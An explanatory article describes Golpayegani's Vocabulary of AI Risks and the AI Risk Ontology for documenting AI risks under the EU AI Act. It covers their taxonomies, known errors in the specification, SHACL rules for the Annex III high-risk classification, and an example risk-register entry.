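# The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR): Delaram Golpayegani's taxonomy for risk documentation under the EU AI Act

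## Why VAIR was made and how it builds on the AI Risk Ontology

The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) is an open vocabulary of 402 terms, readable by both people and software, for describing AI systems, their uses, and their risks. Delaram Golpayegani developed it during her doctorate at Trinity College Dublin, with Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis, and built it around the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), the first law to regulate AI across all sectors. VAIR adds specific terms to the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a smaller and more general scheme by the same researchers. An ontology here is a formal statement of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. VAIR is a taxonomy, a hierarchy in which narrower terms sit under broader ones.

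VAIR and the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) both exist because organisations need to share information about AI risks. The company that builds an AI system, the organisation that uses it and the authority that inspects it need much the same facts about its risks, and those facts go out of date whenever someone retrains a model, swaps a component or puts the system to a new use. In *AIRO*, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2022) attributed the difficulty to how fast the field changes and how many separate parties must share information before anyone can assess a risk. The same factors make audits harder.

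Free text makes risk documentation harder to search. If one supplier writes "unrepresentative training data" and another writes "skewed sample", a careful reader will probably see that they mean the same thing, but a database search for one phrase won't return the other. VAIR provides a single defined term that both suppliers can use instead of their own wording or alongside it.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

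The Act scales its duties to the risk that a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. It bans a few practices and sets its next strictest rules for high-risk AI systems, which providers may put on the market only if they meet a long set of requirements. A system can count as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party check. Annex III lists uses of AI in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. VAIR's terms for uses mostly follow Annex III.

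Most of the work falls on the provider, the person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, the doctoral thesis behind VAIR, concentrates on the provider and on these provisions:

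- Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuous process that runs through the system's whole lifecycle with regular review and updating.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV sets its minimum contents.
- Article 49 requires registration of Annex III systems in an EU database, and Article 71(4) requires that database to hold its information in machine-readable form.

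Article 11, on technical documentation, matters because assessors judge conformity from the documents. A provider who manages a risk well but records it badly still has a compliance problem. Golpayegani and colleagues found that the 2021 draft of Annex IV required more than forty separate pieces of information, from the hardware a system runs on to the severity of each harmful impact.

None of the high-risk rules bind anyone yet, so no provider has had to defend an Annex IV file under them, whatever vocabulary the file used. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU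 AI Act* gives the same dates. A system that reaches the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The Omnibus also changed the paperwork. Small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Providers have less to register if they conclude that their system poses no significant risk even though its use appears in Annex III. The change to Article 77 is probably the most relevant to VAIR. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can now obtain documentation from market surveillance authorities in "accessible language and machine-readable format". This creates a demand that VAIR could meet, but the article does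 not specify a format or vocabulary, so VAIR has no special status.

### The missing standards and their stand-ins

The Omnibus delayed the rules partly because national authorities were late and partly because the standards were. The Act states only essential requirements and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the provider has met the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

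In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, by April 2025. Some of these standards had still not appeared when *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) described the current state of VAIR.

Golpayegani therefore turned to international standards from ISO and IEC that looked like strong candidates for harmonisation. The main ones are ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO 31073 on the vocabulary of risk. She had belonged to the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI since its creation in 2021, so she was well placed to judge which standards were likely to be harmonised. She left out the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and an IEEE standard on ethical concerns because she thought politics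 made the EU unlikely to adopt them.

Golpayegani acknowledges a weakness in this choice. Earlier analysis found the ISO/IEC standards insufficient for the Act, and ISO/IEC 23894 deals mainly with risks to an organisation, while the Act protects people. She used that standard as a guide to which concepts a risk record needs and how they relate, and did not claim that following it amounts to compliance. AIRO uses the Act's definitions and takes a standard's definition only where the Act has none. If the eventual harmonised standards divide the subject differently, both vocabularies will still need revision.

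### How software reads a description

VAIR and AIRO use the Semantic Web, a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for publishing data that different programs can combine. The basic unit is a statement with a subject, a relation and an object. This one comes from the description of Proctify, an invented tool for supervising online exams that Golpayegani and her co-authors use as an example:

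`ex:proctify airo:hasPurpose vair:DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest`

The subject is Proctify, the relation "has purpose" belongs to AIRO, and the object is a VAIR term. A full description consists of many such statements, which software can search, check against rules or print as a document.

The short prefixes before the colons stand for web addresses, so `vair:DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest` expands to a unique identifier that refers to the same term in a provider's file and an inspector's file. The addresses use W3ID, a service for permanent identifiers. If the VAIR documentation moves to another server, its maintainers can redirect the addresses without anyone having to edit old files.

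VAIR defines each term both as a class in an ontology written in OWL, the W3C's Web Ontology Language, and as a concept in SKOS, the W3C's model for vocabularies. A class is a category that can have members and subcategories, while a SKOS concept works more like a subject heading in a library catalogue. This lets a provider use a term as either a value or a category. The Proctify statement uses `DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest` as a value, to state what the tool is for. A provider whose tool only looks for a second person in the room might want something narrower, and could use the same term as a category by defining its own purpose as a kind of `DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest`. Since VAIR places that term under "Detection", and "Detection" under "Purpose", a search that follows the hierarchy would find both tools.

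### AIRO and its definition of risk

AIRO provides the structure for these statements. It has 56 classes, 61 object properties, which relate one thing to another, and three data properties, which hold plain values such as dates. AIRO reuses ten of the classes and nine of the object properties from existing vocabularies, as is common practice on the Semantic Web.

One half of AIRO describes the system's domain, purpose, capability, technique and components, along with its provider, its deployer, the people who operate it and the people subject to it. The other half describes a risk's sources, effects, likelihood and severity, and the controls that apply to it. The relation `hasRisk` joins the halves. In the Proctify description, it connects the tool to the risk of inaccuracy for people with darker skin. Golpayegani and colleagues deliberately did not restrict the subject of `hasRisk`, so a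 provider can attach a risk to the whole system or to a single component, such as a dataset.

AIRO takes the legal roles of provider, deployer and operator from Article 3 of the Act, but most of its risk terms, including risk source, consequence, likelihood and risk control, come from ISO 31073. The researchers wrote their own definition of "risk" because neither source had a suitable one.

| Source | What risk is | Effects that count | What is at stake |
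|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(2) | The probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity | Harm only | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| ISO 31073 | The "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Harm and benefit | An organisation's objectives |
| AIRO | A "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that can cause harm | Harm only | Objectives, and beyond them people, society and the environment |

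The specification, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, adds that a risk is expressed through its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity. AIRO thus keeps ISO's idea of uncertainty and the Act's restriction to harm. Golpayegani defends the longer list by arguing that likelihood and severity alone do not capture the Act's focus on harm to individuals. She also wants each risk tied to its source so that a provider can deal with the cause early.

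This seems right for a record, but it leaves the calculation of risk to the provider. The Act's definition combines two quantities, which at least suggests a way to rank risks. AIRO has a place for each quantity but no rule for combining them. A provider who fills in both can still work out risk in the Act's sense, so nothing legally necessary is missing. The provider must also judge which risks are acceptable, and Golpayegani explicitly puts methods of risk management outside the scope of her work.

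### Why the specific terms moved out of AIRO

Before VAIR existed, an early version of AIRO held both the general concepts and the specific terms, which were modelled as their subclasses. As the specific terms piled up, the ontology became harder to manage and less attractive for others to reuse. The researchers also noticed that successive drafts of the Act and new ISO/IEC standards hardly affected the top-level concepts, while the specific terms kept growing in number and changing. For example, any AI law will need the concept of a purpose, but the list of purposes that concern lawmakers can change, as Annex III did several times before the Act passed.

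AIRO was cut back to its stable part, and the rest was moved into VAIR. Someone who wants a risk vocabulary for one industry can now use AIRO alone and add their own terms, without first removing a few hundred that do not apply.

VAIR first appeared publicly in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023), a paper for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Chicago. The paper analysed the clauses of Annex III to find which facts about a system make it high-risk, and VAIR supplied terms for stating those facts. The Act was still changing at the time, and the work on AIRO and VAIR spanned seven published versions of it, from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 to the final text of July 2024.

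Some of the changes involved terms that were easy to misread. The Council's text of November 2022, on which Golpayegani and colleagues based their FAccT presentation, used "user" for the organisation under whose authority a system runs, so they had to explain in their slides that this did not mean the end-user. The final Act uses "deployer" instead. AIRO now uses "AI Deployer" for the legal role and "AI User" for whoever interacts with the system.

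When lawmakers dropped certain uses from Annex III, the researchers kept the corresponding purposes in VAIR for completeness. That is sensible for a general vocabulary, but it means that a purpose listed in VAIR is not necessarily high-risk under the current Act. The team did not release numbered versions during development because they wanted one stable release that matched the final Act. The intermediate changes are recorded only in the project's commit history on GitHub. Two documents that cite "VAIR version 1" may therefore rely on different sets of terms, so it helps to include a date in the citation.

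The 2025 thesis brought AIRO and VAIR together with the tools that use them, such as rules for identifying high-risk systems. The later Omnibus added prohibitions to Article 5 and removed two items from the registration annex, but it left Annex III unamended, so it gives no new reason to revise VAIR's purposes.

VAIR's terms come from the Act, from ISO/IEC 22989 and from the taxonomy of AI Watch, the European Commission's in-house knowledge service on AI. Golpayegani and colleagues do not present the vocabulary as exhaustive. They included what they needed to answer the questions they had set for it and to build their own tools, because dozens of AI risk taxonomies already existed and a common one would have needed the agreement of many more parties.

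VAIR has a permanent web address, and anyone may reuse, change and redistribute it under a CC-BY-4.0 licence if they credit its makers. The specification, *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, is labelled "Unofficial Draft" and carries a notice that it has "no official standing of any kind" and no backing from any standards organisation. A W3C community group has since added concepts from VAIR to its Data Privacy Vocabulary, but using VAIR's terms does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act.

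## What VAIR contains and how it separates sources, consequences and impacts

VAIR's 402 terms form 21 taxonomies, for which Golpayegani and colleagues give these counts:

| Group | Taxonomy | Terms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Techniques | 17 | Supervised Learning |
| | Capabilities | 32 | Speech Recognition |
| | Types of AI system | 13 | Expert System |
| | Components | 23 | Decision Tree |
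| | Lifecycle phases | 10 | Retirement |
| | Modalities | 4 | Safety Component |
| | Outputs | 5 | Prediction |
| Use of AI | Purposes | 118 | Assessing Creditworthiness |
| | Domains | 11 | Education |
| | Levels of automation | 7 | Partial Automation |
| | Types of human involvement | 6 | Uninformed Involvement |
| | Modes of output controllability | 6 | Challenge Output |
| Risk | Risk sources | 44 | Data Poisoning |
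| | Consequences | 4 | Degraded Accuracy |
| | Impacts | 5 | Physical Injury |
| | Risk controls | 20 | Human Oversight Measure |
| | Areas of impact | 7 | Right To Non-discrimination |
| Stakeholders | AI operators | 17 | Judicial Authority |
| | AI subjects | 17 | Visa Applicant |
| Documents and standards | Documentation | 13 | Test Report |
| | Standards | 23 | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 |

Purposes make up 29% of the vocabulary. The five risk taxonomies contain 80 terms in total, 64 of them for sources and controls.

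Some of the smaller taxonomies describe how much control people have. Levels of automation run from `NoAutomation`, where a person controls everything, to `Autonomy`, where a system can change its own goals without outside oversight. Types of human involvement cover, for instance, whether a person knows that an AI system is in use. Modes of output controllability cover what someone can do about a result, such as challenge it, correct it or opt out of it. Proctify, the invented exam tool, has `PartialAutomation` because it raises an alarm and a human instructor decides what to do.

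### Techniques, capabilities and purposes

A technique is a method developers use to build a system, a capability is something the system can do, and a purpose is the goal someone uses it for. For example, Uber's Real-Time ID Check, which Golpayegani and colleagues took as a test case, used face recognition to make sure that only the registered driver was using an account. The technique would be `MachineLearning`, the capability `FaceRecognition` and the purpose `IdentiftyingIndividuals` (the misspelling is VAIR's own).

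If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract. The system therefore has another purpose, `MakingContractTerminationDecision`, which matters more legally. Golpayegani and colleagues consider the system high-risk because Annex III covers AI that makes decisions about the terms of someone's work. A phone app that sorts holiday photos could have the same technique and capability without being covered by Annex III. Annex III mostly lists uses rather than technologies, which is the main reason VAIR has so many purposes.

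The line between capability and purpose isn't always clear in VAIR. It lists `EmotionRecognition` as a capability and both `RecognisingEmotions` and `DetectingEmotionalState` as purposes, with definitions that mean practically the same thing. Two suppliers with identical products could easily choose different terms, which a shared vocabulary should prevent.

### How the terms follow Annex III

VAIR's terms for domains, purposes, operators and subjects stay close to the wording of the Act, as these three clauses show:

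| Annex III clause | What it covers | Matching VAIR terms |
|---|---|---|
| Point 4(b), employment | Decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships" | Purpose: `MakingDecisionOnTermsOfWorkRelatedRelations`. Subject: `Employee` |
| Point 5(a), public services | Evaluating whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance" | Purpose: `EvaluatingEligibilityForPublicAssistanceServices`. Operators: `PublicAuthority`, `PublicAuthorityAgent` |
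| Point 6(e), law enforcement | "Profiling of natural persons" while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes | Capability: `Profiling`. Purposes: `DetectingCriminalOffences`, `InvestigatingCriminalOffences`, `ProsecutingCriminalOffences`. Operators: `LawEnforcementAuthority` and five others |

Some of VAIR's odder entries come from the wording of point 6(e), which covers law enforcement authorities, anyone acting on their behalf, and the EU "institutions, bodies, offices or agencies" that support them. VAIR has a separate term for each, so `EUInstitution`, `EUBody`, `EUOffice` and `EUAgency` are four of the 17 operators listed. Few people would need to tell them apart, but the separate terms let a compliance officer match the clause to VAIR without interpreting it.

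The domains also come from Annex III, which has eight headings. VAIR turns these into 11 domains by splitting the compound headings, so migration, asylum and border control become three separate domains. It has no domain for biometrics, which is a technology rather than a sector, and instead lists terms such as `BiometricIdentification` under capabilities.

This closeness to the Act causes problems. VAIR has no domain for healthcare, so the maker of an AI diagnostic device, which could well be high-risk under Annex I, would have to define one. The VAIR specification also puts `Police` under `EmergencyServiceProvider`, with the fire brigade, but not under `LawEnforcementAuthority`. It probably uses the emergency category because Annex III mentions the police in its clause on emergency calls. If a provider enters only `Police` as the operator of a crime-prediction system, a search for systems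 that law enforcement authorities use will miss it.

### From biased data to a wronged student

VAIR's risk terms depend on five concepts from AIRO:

- A risk source is an element that "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk".
- A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, insofar as it affects objectives.
- An impact is the outcome of a consequence for individuals, groups, society or the environment.
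- An area of impact is the protected interest that an impact touches. VAIR's terms for it are freedom, safety, health (physical and psychological) and rights, with non-discrimination as the only specific right.
- A risk control is a measure that detects, mitigates or eliminates any of the other elements. ISO 31073 speaks only of controlling risks, but in AIRO a control can also apply to a source, a consequence or an impact.

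Suppose that the people who labelled Proctify's training videos marked students with darker skin as suspicious too often. A provider could record what follows like this:

1. The risk source is `BiasedTrainingData`.
2. The risk is that the system will wrongly flag students with darker skin. VAIR, despite its name, has no terms for risks themselves, so the provider has to name this one. The Proctify description has its own `inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin`.
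3. The consequence is `DegradedAccuracy`, because more of the alarms are false.
4. The impact is that an instructor accuses an innocent student of cheating. The closest VAIR term is `PsychologicalHarm`. If the university also annuls the student's exam, no VAIR impact describes that.
5. The area of impact is `RightToNondiscrimination`.

Discrimination appears in this record only at the end, as the right at stake. The provider can attach controls at different points in the chain. `BiasDetection` would apply to the training data, while a `HumanOversightMeasure`, such as having an instructor watch the video before contacting the student, would counter the impact.

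VAIR separates consequences from impacts in response to the criticism that the ISO/IEC standards are written from the organisation's perspective on risk. Golpayegani takes this criticism from a 2023 report by Soler Garrido and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A company that considered only its own objectives could record the outcome of Uber's failures as lawsuits and bad publicity, without mentioning the drivers who lost their work.

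Golpayegani notes that the gap is narrower in practice, because harm to people creates reputational risk for the company responsible, and breaking the Act is itself a risk. This gives companies a reason to care about the harm, but it doesn't ensure that they document who was harmed. A separate concept for impact gives providers a place to record this. It addresses the complaint about as well as a vocabulary can, though it can't make providers record the impact honestly, or at all.

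VAIR also departs further from ISO than AIRO's definition of consequence suggests. Its four consequences are bias, decreased robustness, decreased security and degraded accuracy, which all describe the AI system rather than an organisation's finances or reputation. A provider that wants to record AI system risks and business risks in one register would need to add the business consequences itself.

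### Where the distinctions get difficult

VAIR classes `LowAccuracy` as a risk source and `DegradedAccuracy` as a consequence. It defines the first as inaccuracy in the system's outputs and the second as a loss of accuracy after a risk has materialised. If a system was right only 80% of the time from the start, a provider would record low accuracy as the source of any resulting problems. If its accuracy fell from 95% to 80% after someone tampered with the training data, the provider would record the drop as a consequence.

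This is coherent, but the degraded system is now also inaccurate, and its errors can create further risks. The same inaccuracy can therefore be a consequence in one chain and a risk source in another. This is also true of robustness and security, so three of VAIR's four consequences each closely match a risk source. A search of records for accuracy problems may miss some if it doesn't include both terms.

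The remaining consequence, `Bias`, is harder to classify. VAIR defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups". Treating people differently already affects them, so it would be an impact under AIRO's definition. Calling bias a consequence works well enough for a skewed statistical result that nobody has acted on yet, but it works badly for Uber's drivers, because the difference in treatment was itself the harm.

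VAIR lists `Overreliance`, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, as an impact, though it often causes harm to someone other than the user. For example, Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a victim of gender violence will be attacked again. Officers could raise the system's score if they thought it too low, but according to an external audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite, they mostly accepted it despite warning signs. Their overreliance could leave a victim whose score was too low without police protection.

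A provider can probably get around this by entering overreliance as both an impact and a risk source, because the researchers deliberately let some classes overlap. But VAIR lists overreliance only under impacts, so a provider who works down the list of risk sources won't be reminded of it.

### Why there are so few terms for harm

VAIR has 118 purposes but only nine terms for consequences and impacts together. One of the five impacts, `WellbeingImpact`, is a heading, and another is overreliance. The only specific harms are physical injury, psychological harm and distortion of human behaviour. VAIR has no term for losing a job, being refused a benefit, losing money or having private information exposed. AIRO's definition of impact includes society and the environment, but VAIR has no impact specific to either.

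Of VAIR's 44 risk sources, 25 concern data. Fifteen of those come from combining five defects (biased, erroneous, incomplete, irrelevant and unrepresentative) with three kinds of dataset (training, validation and test). `ModelRiskSource` and `SystemRiskSource` have no narrower terms. VAIR has several terms for attacks but none for ordinary misuse, although Article 9 of the Act requires providers to consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee.

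Golpayegani acknowledges that VAIR contains few risk terms, because her sources had little information about AI risks and because such risks depend heavily on context. She does not really see this as a limitation, since open and standardised formats let anyone add terms.

VAIR has many more purposes than harms because it draws on the Act, which describes high-risk uses at length but gives much less detail about how they go wrong. However, Golpayegani chose her sources, and others were available. In 2024 she and Pandit co-wrote a taxonomy of AI harms that has 69 subcategories, by Golpayegani and colleagues' count. VAIR could have borrowed a dozen of the most common without claiming to be complete.

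Dependence on context is a better reason for listing few entries in some parts of VAIR than in others. The problems that can arise inside a system vary a lot with its design and setting, but the harms that people suffer vary less. Losing a job, for example, is the same harm whether face recognition or a faulty performance score caused it. Purposes also depend on context, yet VAIR lists 118 of them.

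VAIR's structure suggests that a provider can also express a harm by combining the person affected with the area of impact. For example, `Employee` with `RightToNondiscrimination` indicates discrimination at work, but it doesn't distinguish a dismissal from a missed promotion. The method is also limited because VAIR lists only one specific right. A provider whose system violates privacy or the right to a fair trial can use only the general term `Right`.

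The strongest reply is that companies can extend VAIR, and for a single company that is probably enough. It can define "wrongful dismissal" as a kind of impact and use the term consistently in its own records. Extending VAIR works less well for sharing information, which was the reason for making it. If one supplier adds "wrongful dismissal" and another adds "unfair termination", a search for impacts will find both, but the data won't show that they mean the same thing. The thesis lists using large language models to add terms to VAIR as future work. That could produce candidates quickly, but people would still have to agree on which ones to use.

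### What VAIR leaves out

VAIR covers AI systems but not general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models that developers use to build many different products. The 2021 draft of the Act placed no duties on these models. Lawmakers added duties later, largely in response to progress in large language models, and Golpayegani saw these rules as separate from the process for high-risk systems. AIRO has a class for general-purpose models, but VAIR has no terms for different kinds of them.

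That limit is reasonable for a doctoral project, but it also affects systems that VAIR is supposed to cover. For example, Annex III still applies to a recruitment tool built on a large language model. VAIR's components include convolutional and recurrent neural networks but not the transformer, the design that most current language models use. Its content-generation purposes cover audio, images and video but not text. Its risk sources include nothing specific to invented facts or to instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

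AIRO and VAIR also don't describe activities over time. VAIR has a term for a post-market monitoring plan, but no way to record which of the planned checks a provider carried out. Golpayegani says the two vocabularies are therefore insufficient for producing the technical documentation that Annex IV requires. She also leaves out the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out under Article 27.

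### Errors in the specification

The VAIR specification has some errors that could trip up anyone who uses it. Most concern the terms themselves:

- `MakingContractTerminationDecision` appears twice, with two different definitions, so the page really has 117 purposes.
- `AGI` and `GeneralAI` are separate terms with the same definition and the same ISO source.
- `ContentGeneration` has the definition of `GeneratingAudioContent`, one of its own narrower terms.
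- `LieDetection` is in the list of capabilities, but its parent term is `Detection`, which is a purpose. A search through the hierarchy for capabilities would miss it.
- The page has 16 AI subjects, not the 17 that Golpayegani and colleagues count. The Proctify description uses `vair:Student`, which is not on the page, so that may be the missing one. It also uses a term for the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 that the page doesn't have.

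Errors in the identifiers are more serious, because software matches terms by their exact address. In the November 2025 copy of the page, `DeepLearning` and `API` have addresses outside VAIR's namespace, apparently because editing software left a default in place. The Proctify description uses `vair:DeepLearning`, which expands to a different address, so a program would treat the two as unrelated. The same copy has "wwww" instead of "www" in the address for the `vair` prefix, and anyone who pasted that address into a file would create identifiers that match nothing in VAIR.

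The maintainers could correct most of this in an afternoon. The misspelled identifiers, such as `IdentiftyingIndividuals` and `PerfomanceRiskSource`, are harder to fix because existing files may already contain them. To avoid breaking those files, the maintainers would have to keep the old identifiers and link them to the corrected ones.

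## Using VAIR to classify an AI system and record its risks

A provider that wants to know whether Annex III covers its system can start with five questions:

1. In which domain will people use the system?
2. What is its purpose?
3. Which capability does it use to achieve that purpose?
4. Who is the deployer?
5. Who is the AI subject, the person the system affects?

Golpayegani derived these five concepts from Annex III, and the Act itself doesn't list them. She annotated each of the annex's 25 uses by hand, marked the facts that made it high-risk, and looked for the smallest set of concepts that could distinguish the uses. She and her colleagues presented the result in their 2023 FAccT paper. She repeated the exercise on five versions of the Act, and the same five concepts were enough each time. This suggests that they will still be enough after later changes to Annex III, which the Commission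 can amend without a new law. The evidence is limited, though, because all five versions came from one legislative process.

The clauses changed more between the Council's draft and the final Act. In their 2023 slides, Golpayegani and colleagues described a system that a law enforcement authority uses to assess suspects' past criminal behaviour, and concluded that it was very likely high-risk under point 6(e) of the draft. In the final Act, point 6(d) covers assessing past criminal behaviour, and point 6(e) covers profiling during criminal investigations. A provider could keep the same five answers but would need new rules to interpret them.

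### The rule for point 6(e)

Golpayegani wrote these rules in SHACL, a W3C language for checking whether data meets stated conditions. The rule for point 6(e) has five conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

| Question | AIRO relation | Accepted VAIR terms |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | `isAppliedWithinDomain` | `LawEnforcement` |
| Purpose | `hasPurpose` | `DetectingCriminalOffences`, `InvestigatingCriminalOffences` or `ProsecutingCriminalOffences` |
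| Capability | `hasCapability` | `Profiling` |
| Deployer | `isDeployedBy` | `LawEnforcementAuthority`, `LawEnforcementAuthorityAgent`, `EUInstitution`, `EUBody`, `EUOffice` or `EUAgency` |
| AI subject | `hasAISubject` | `NaturalPerson` |

Software that profiles people to help a police force find burglars would meet all five conditions. If a bank used the same software to look for fraud among its customers, the software would fail the conditions on domain and deployer, so point 6(e) wouldn't apply.

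Golpayegani wrote the rule as a negation because SHACL checkers give details only when data fails a check. The rule requires that a system does *not* meet all five conditions, so a high-risk system fails, and the checker returns a report with the message "High-Risk as per AI Act Annex III-6e" and a shortened version of the clause. The provider can then compare the result with the law. If she had listed the five conditions as requirements, a high-risk system would have passed without a report, and every system that didn't meet them all would have produced an error report.

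Golpayegani wrote one set of rules for the Council's 2022 draft of the AI Act and another for the final Act, and a program can check the same description of an AI system against both. If the Commission proposed a new high-risk use, it could write a rule for that use and see which existing systems the proposal would affect.

The published rule for point 6(e) can also give wrong answers because of how SHACL treats multiple or missing values. The condition on purpose applies to *every* purpose in the description. Suppose the burglary software also assigns officers to patrols, and the provider adds `AllocatingTasks` as another purpose. The condition no longer holds, so the checker classifies the software as not high-risk. If the provider lists no purpose, the checker treats the condition as met because no purpose violates it.

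Wrongly passing a system is worse than a false alarm, which at least makes someone look again. SHACL can also express "at least one purpose is of this kind", which would solve the problem with lists, but the provider would then need a separate check for missing information. Entering `Police` as the deployer also causes a wrong pass, because VAIR doesn't class the police as a law enforcement authority.

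### The web tool and its limits

Golpayegani also built a free web tool based on these rules. The user chooses a value for each of the five concepts from lists of VAIR terms. The tool turns the answers into a machine-readable description, checks it against the Annex III rules, and shows the result with a short report. It doesn't ask for personal information, and anyone can modify its code under the MIT licence.

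The result depends on how well the user describes the system. For example, a company that supplied face recognition for Uber's driver checks might honestly enter "identifying individuals" as the purpose. Point 4(b), on employment, would apply only if someone also recorded that failed checks ended drivers' contracts, and the supplier might not know that. Choosing a purpose can therefore settle most of the legal question before the tool runs, even though the questions look factual.

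The tool also covers only Annex III. Golpayegani tried the five concepts on two Annex I product laws, those on toys and medical devices, and found that they weren't enough. She had to add modality to distinguish an AI toy from an AI safety component inside a toy. Even then, someone must check whether the product law requires a third-party assessment. She left the other Annex I laws to people who know those industries better, and considered it an open question how far the five concepts would help there.

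For the practices that Article 5 prohibits, Golpayegani dropped the concept of the deployer and added four others: the data processed, the place of use, the consequence and the impact. She and her colleagues say that their SHACL rules cover Article 5 as well as Annex III, but the web tool doesn't include prohibited practices. Identifying these automatically would also be harder, because Article 5 bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and the Act gives no threshold for "significant". Golpayegani therefore left severity out of her model of Article 5.

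Another limit concerns Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify if it is only meant to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them
- prepare for an assessment that Annex III covers

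The Act's recitals list detecting duplicates among a large number of applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. A provider of such a tool for recruiters might reasonably choose `JobApplicationFiltering` as its purpose and get the result "high-risk", even though the tool probably qualifies for the exemption. None of the five questions covers how much a system's output influences a decision. The result therefore means only that Annex III lists the use, and the provider still has to assess the exemption separately.

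A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Golpayegani notes that wrongly treating a high-risk system as exempt can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, so it isn't available for systems under point 6(e). A program could use VAIR's `Profiling` term to find the systems this exclusion affects, if their descriptions are complete.

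Golpayegani and colleagues recommend that providers repeat the classification after a substantial modification, such as a change to any of the five answers, and whenever the Commission amends Annex III. Machine-readable descriptions are most useful here because the provider can change one value and run the check again.

### A risk-register entry for Proctify

Once a provider knows that its system is high-risk, it needs a risk register, which is an up-to-date record of the risks and how the provider is addressing them. Proctify, the invented exam tool, falls under point 3(d) of Annex III, which covers detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. It uses a webcam to analyse a student's head position, gaze and facial landmarks, and a model classifies the behaviour as suspicious or not.

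Golpayegani lists four risks for Proctify, each of which would need its own entry. The system may be less accurate for students with darker skin, raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses, and produce both more false alarms and more missed detections for students whose health or disability affects their facial behaviour. Instructors may also trust its alarms too readily.

The entry below records the risk to students with darker skin. The system, the risk, and bias testing as a control come from the short machine-readable description that Golpayegani and colleagues published. The other values are illustrative.

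| Field | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Proctify, version 1.0.2 | Provider |
| Risk | `ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin` | Provider |
| Risk source | `vair:UnrepresentativeTrainingData` | VAIR |
| Consequence | `vair:DegradedAccuracy` | VAIR |
| Impact | `vair:PsychologicalHarm` | VAIR |
| Area of impact | `vair:RightToNondiscrimination` | VAIR |
| Affected people | Students with darker skin | Provider, as a narrower kind of `vair:Student` |
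| Likelihood | High | Provider |
| Severity | Medium | Provider |
| Controls | `ex:bias_testing`, and new training videos | Provider, under `vair:BiasDetection` and `vair:MitigationMeasure` |
| Residual risk | Low likelihood, medium severity | Provider |

VAIR supplies terms, such as those for the risk's source and impact, that make the entry comparable with others. The provider supplies the ratings, because the VAIR specification has no scale for likelihood, severity or residual risk (the risk that remains after the controls). W3C's *Risk Concepts*, the risk extension of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, includes five levels of likelihood and three of severity that the provider could use, though two providers could still disagree about what counts as "high".

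The provider must also say what the likelihood refers to. In AIRO, Golpayegani and colleagues allow separate likelihoods for the risk source, the risk and the consequence. The Proctify team might be certain that its training videos underrepresent students with darker skin, but think it much less likely that an instructor will wrongly accuse one of them. A single "high" in the register would hide that difference. In the table, the likelihood is that of the risk itself, a false alarm about such a student during an exam.

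The residual risk depends on both controls. Bias testing can show that the false alarms fall unevenly, but it doesn't correct the imbalance. The lower likelihood in the last row assumes that the provider has retrained the model on the new videos and that the alarms have improved.

### Searching many entries

One such entry isn't much better than a paragraph in a document. The advantage comes when an authority or a large company has hundreds of them and wants to know which systems could lead to discrimination. This query, in the W3C's query language SPARQL, would find them:

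```
SELECT ?system ?risk WHERE {
  ?system airo:hasRisk ?risk .
  ?risk airo:hasConsequence ?consequence .
  ?consequence airo:hasImpact ?impact .
  ?impact airo:hasImpactOnArea vair:RightToNondiscrimination .
}
```

Each word with a question mark is a blank for the software to fill. The query follows the chain from a system to its risks, their consequences and their impacts, and keeps only impacts on the right to non-discrimination. It would return Proctify along with, say, a recruitment tool from another supplier, even if the two suppliers named their risks in different languages.

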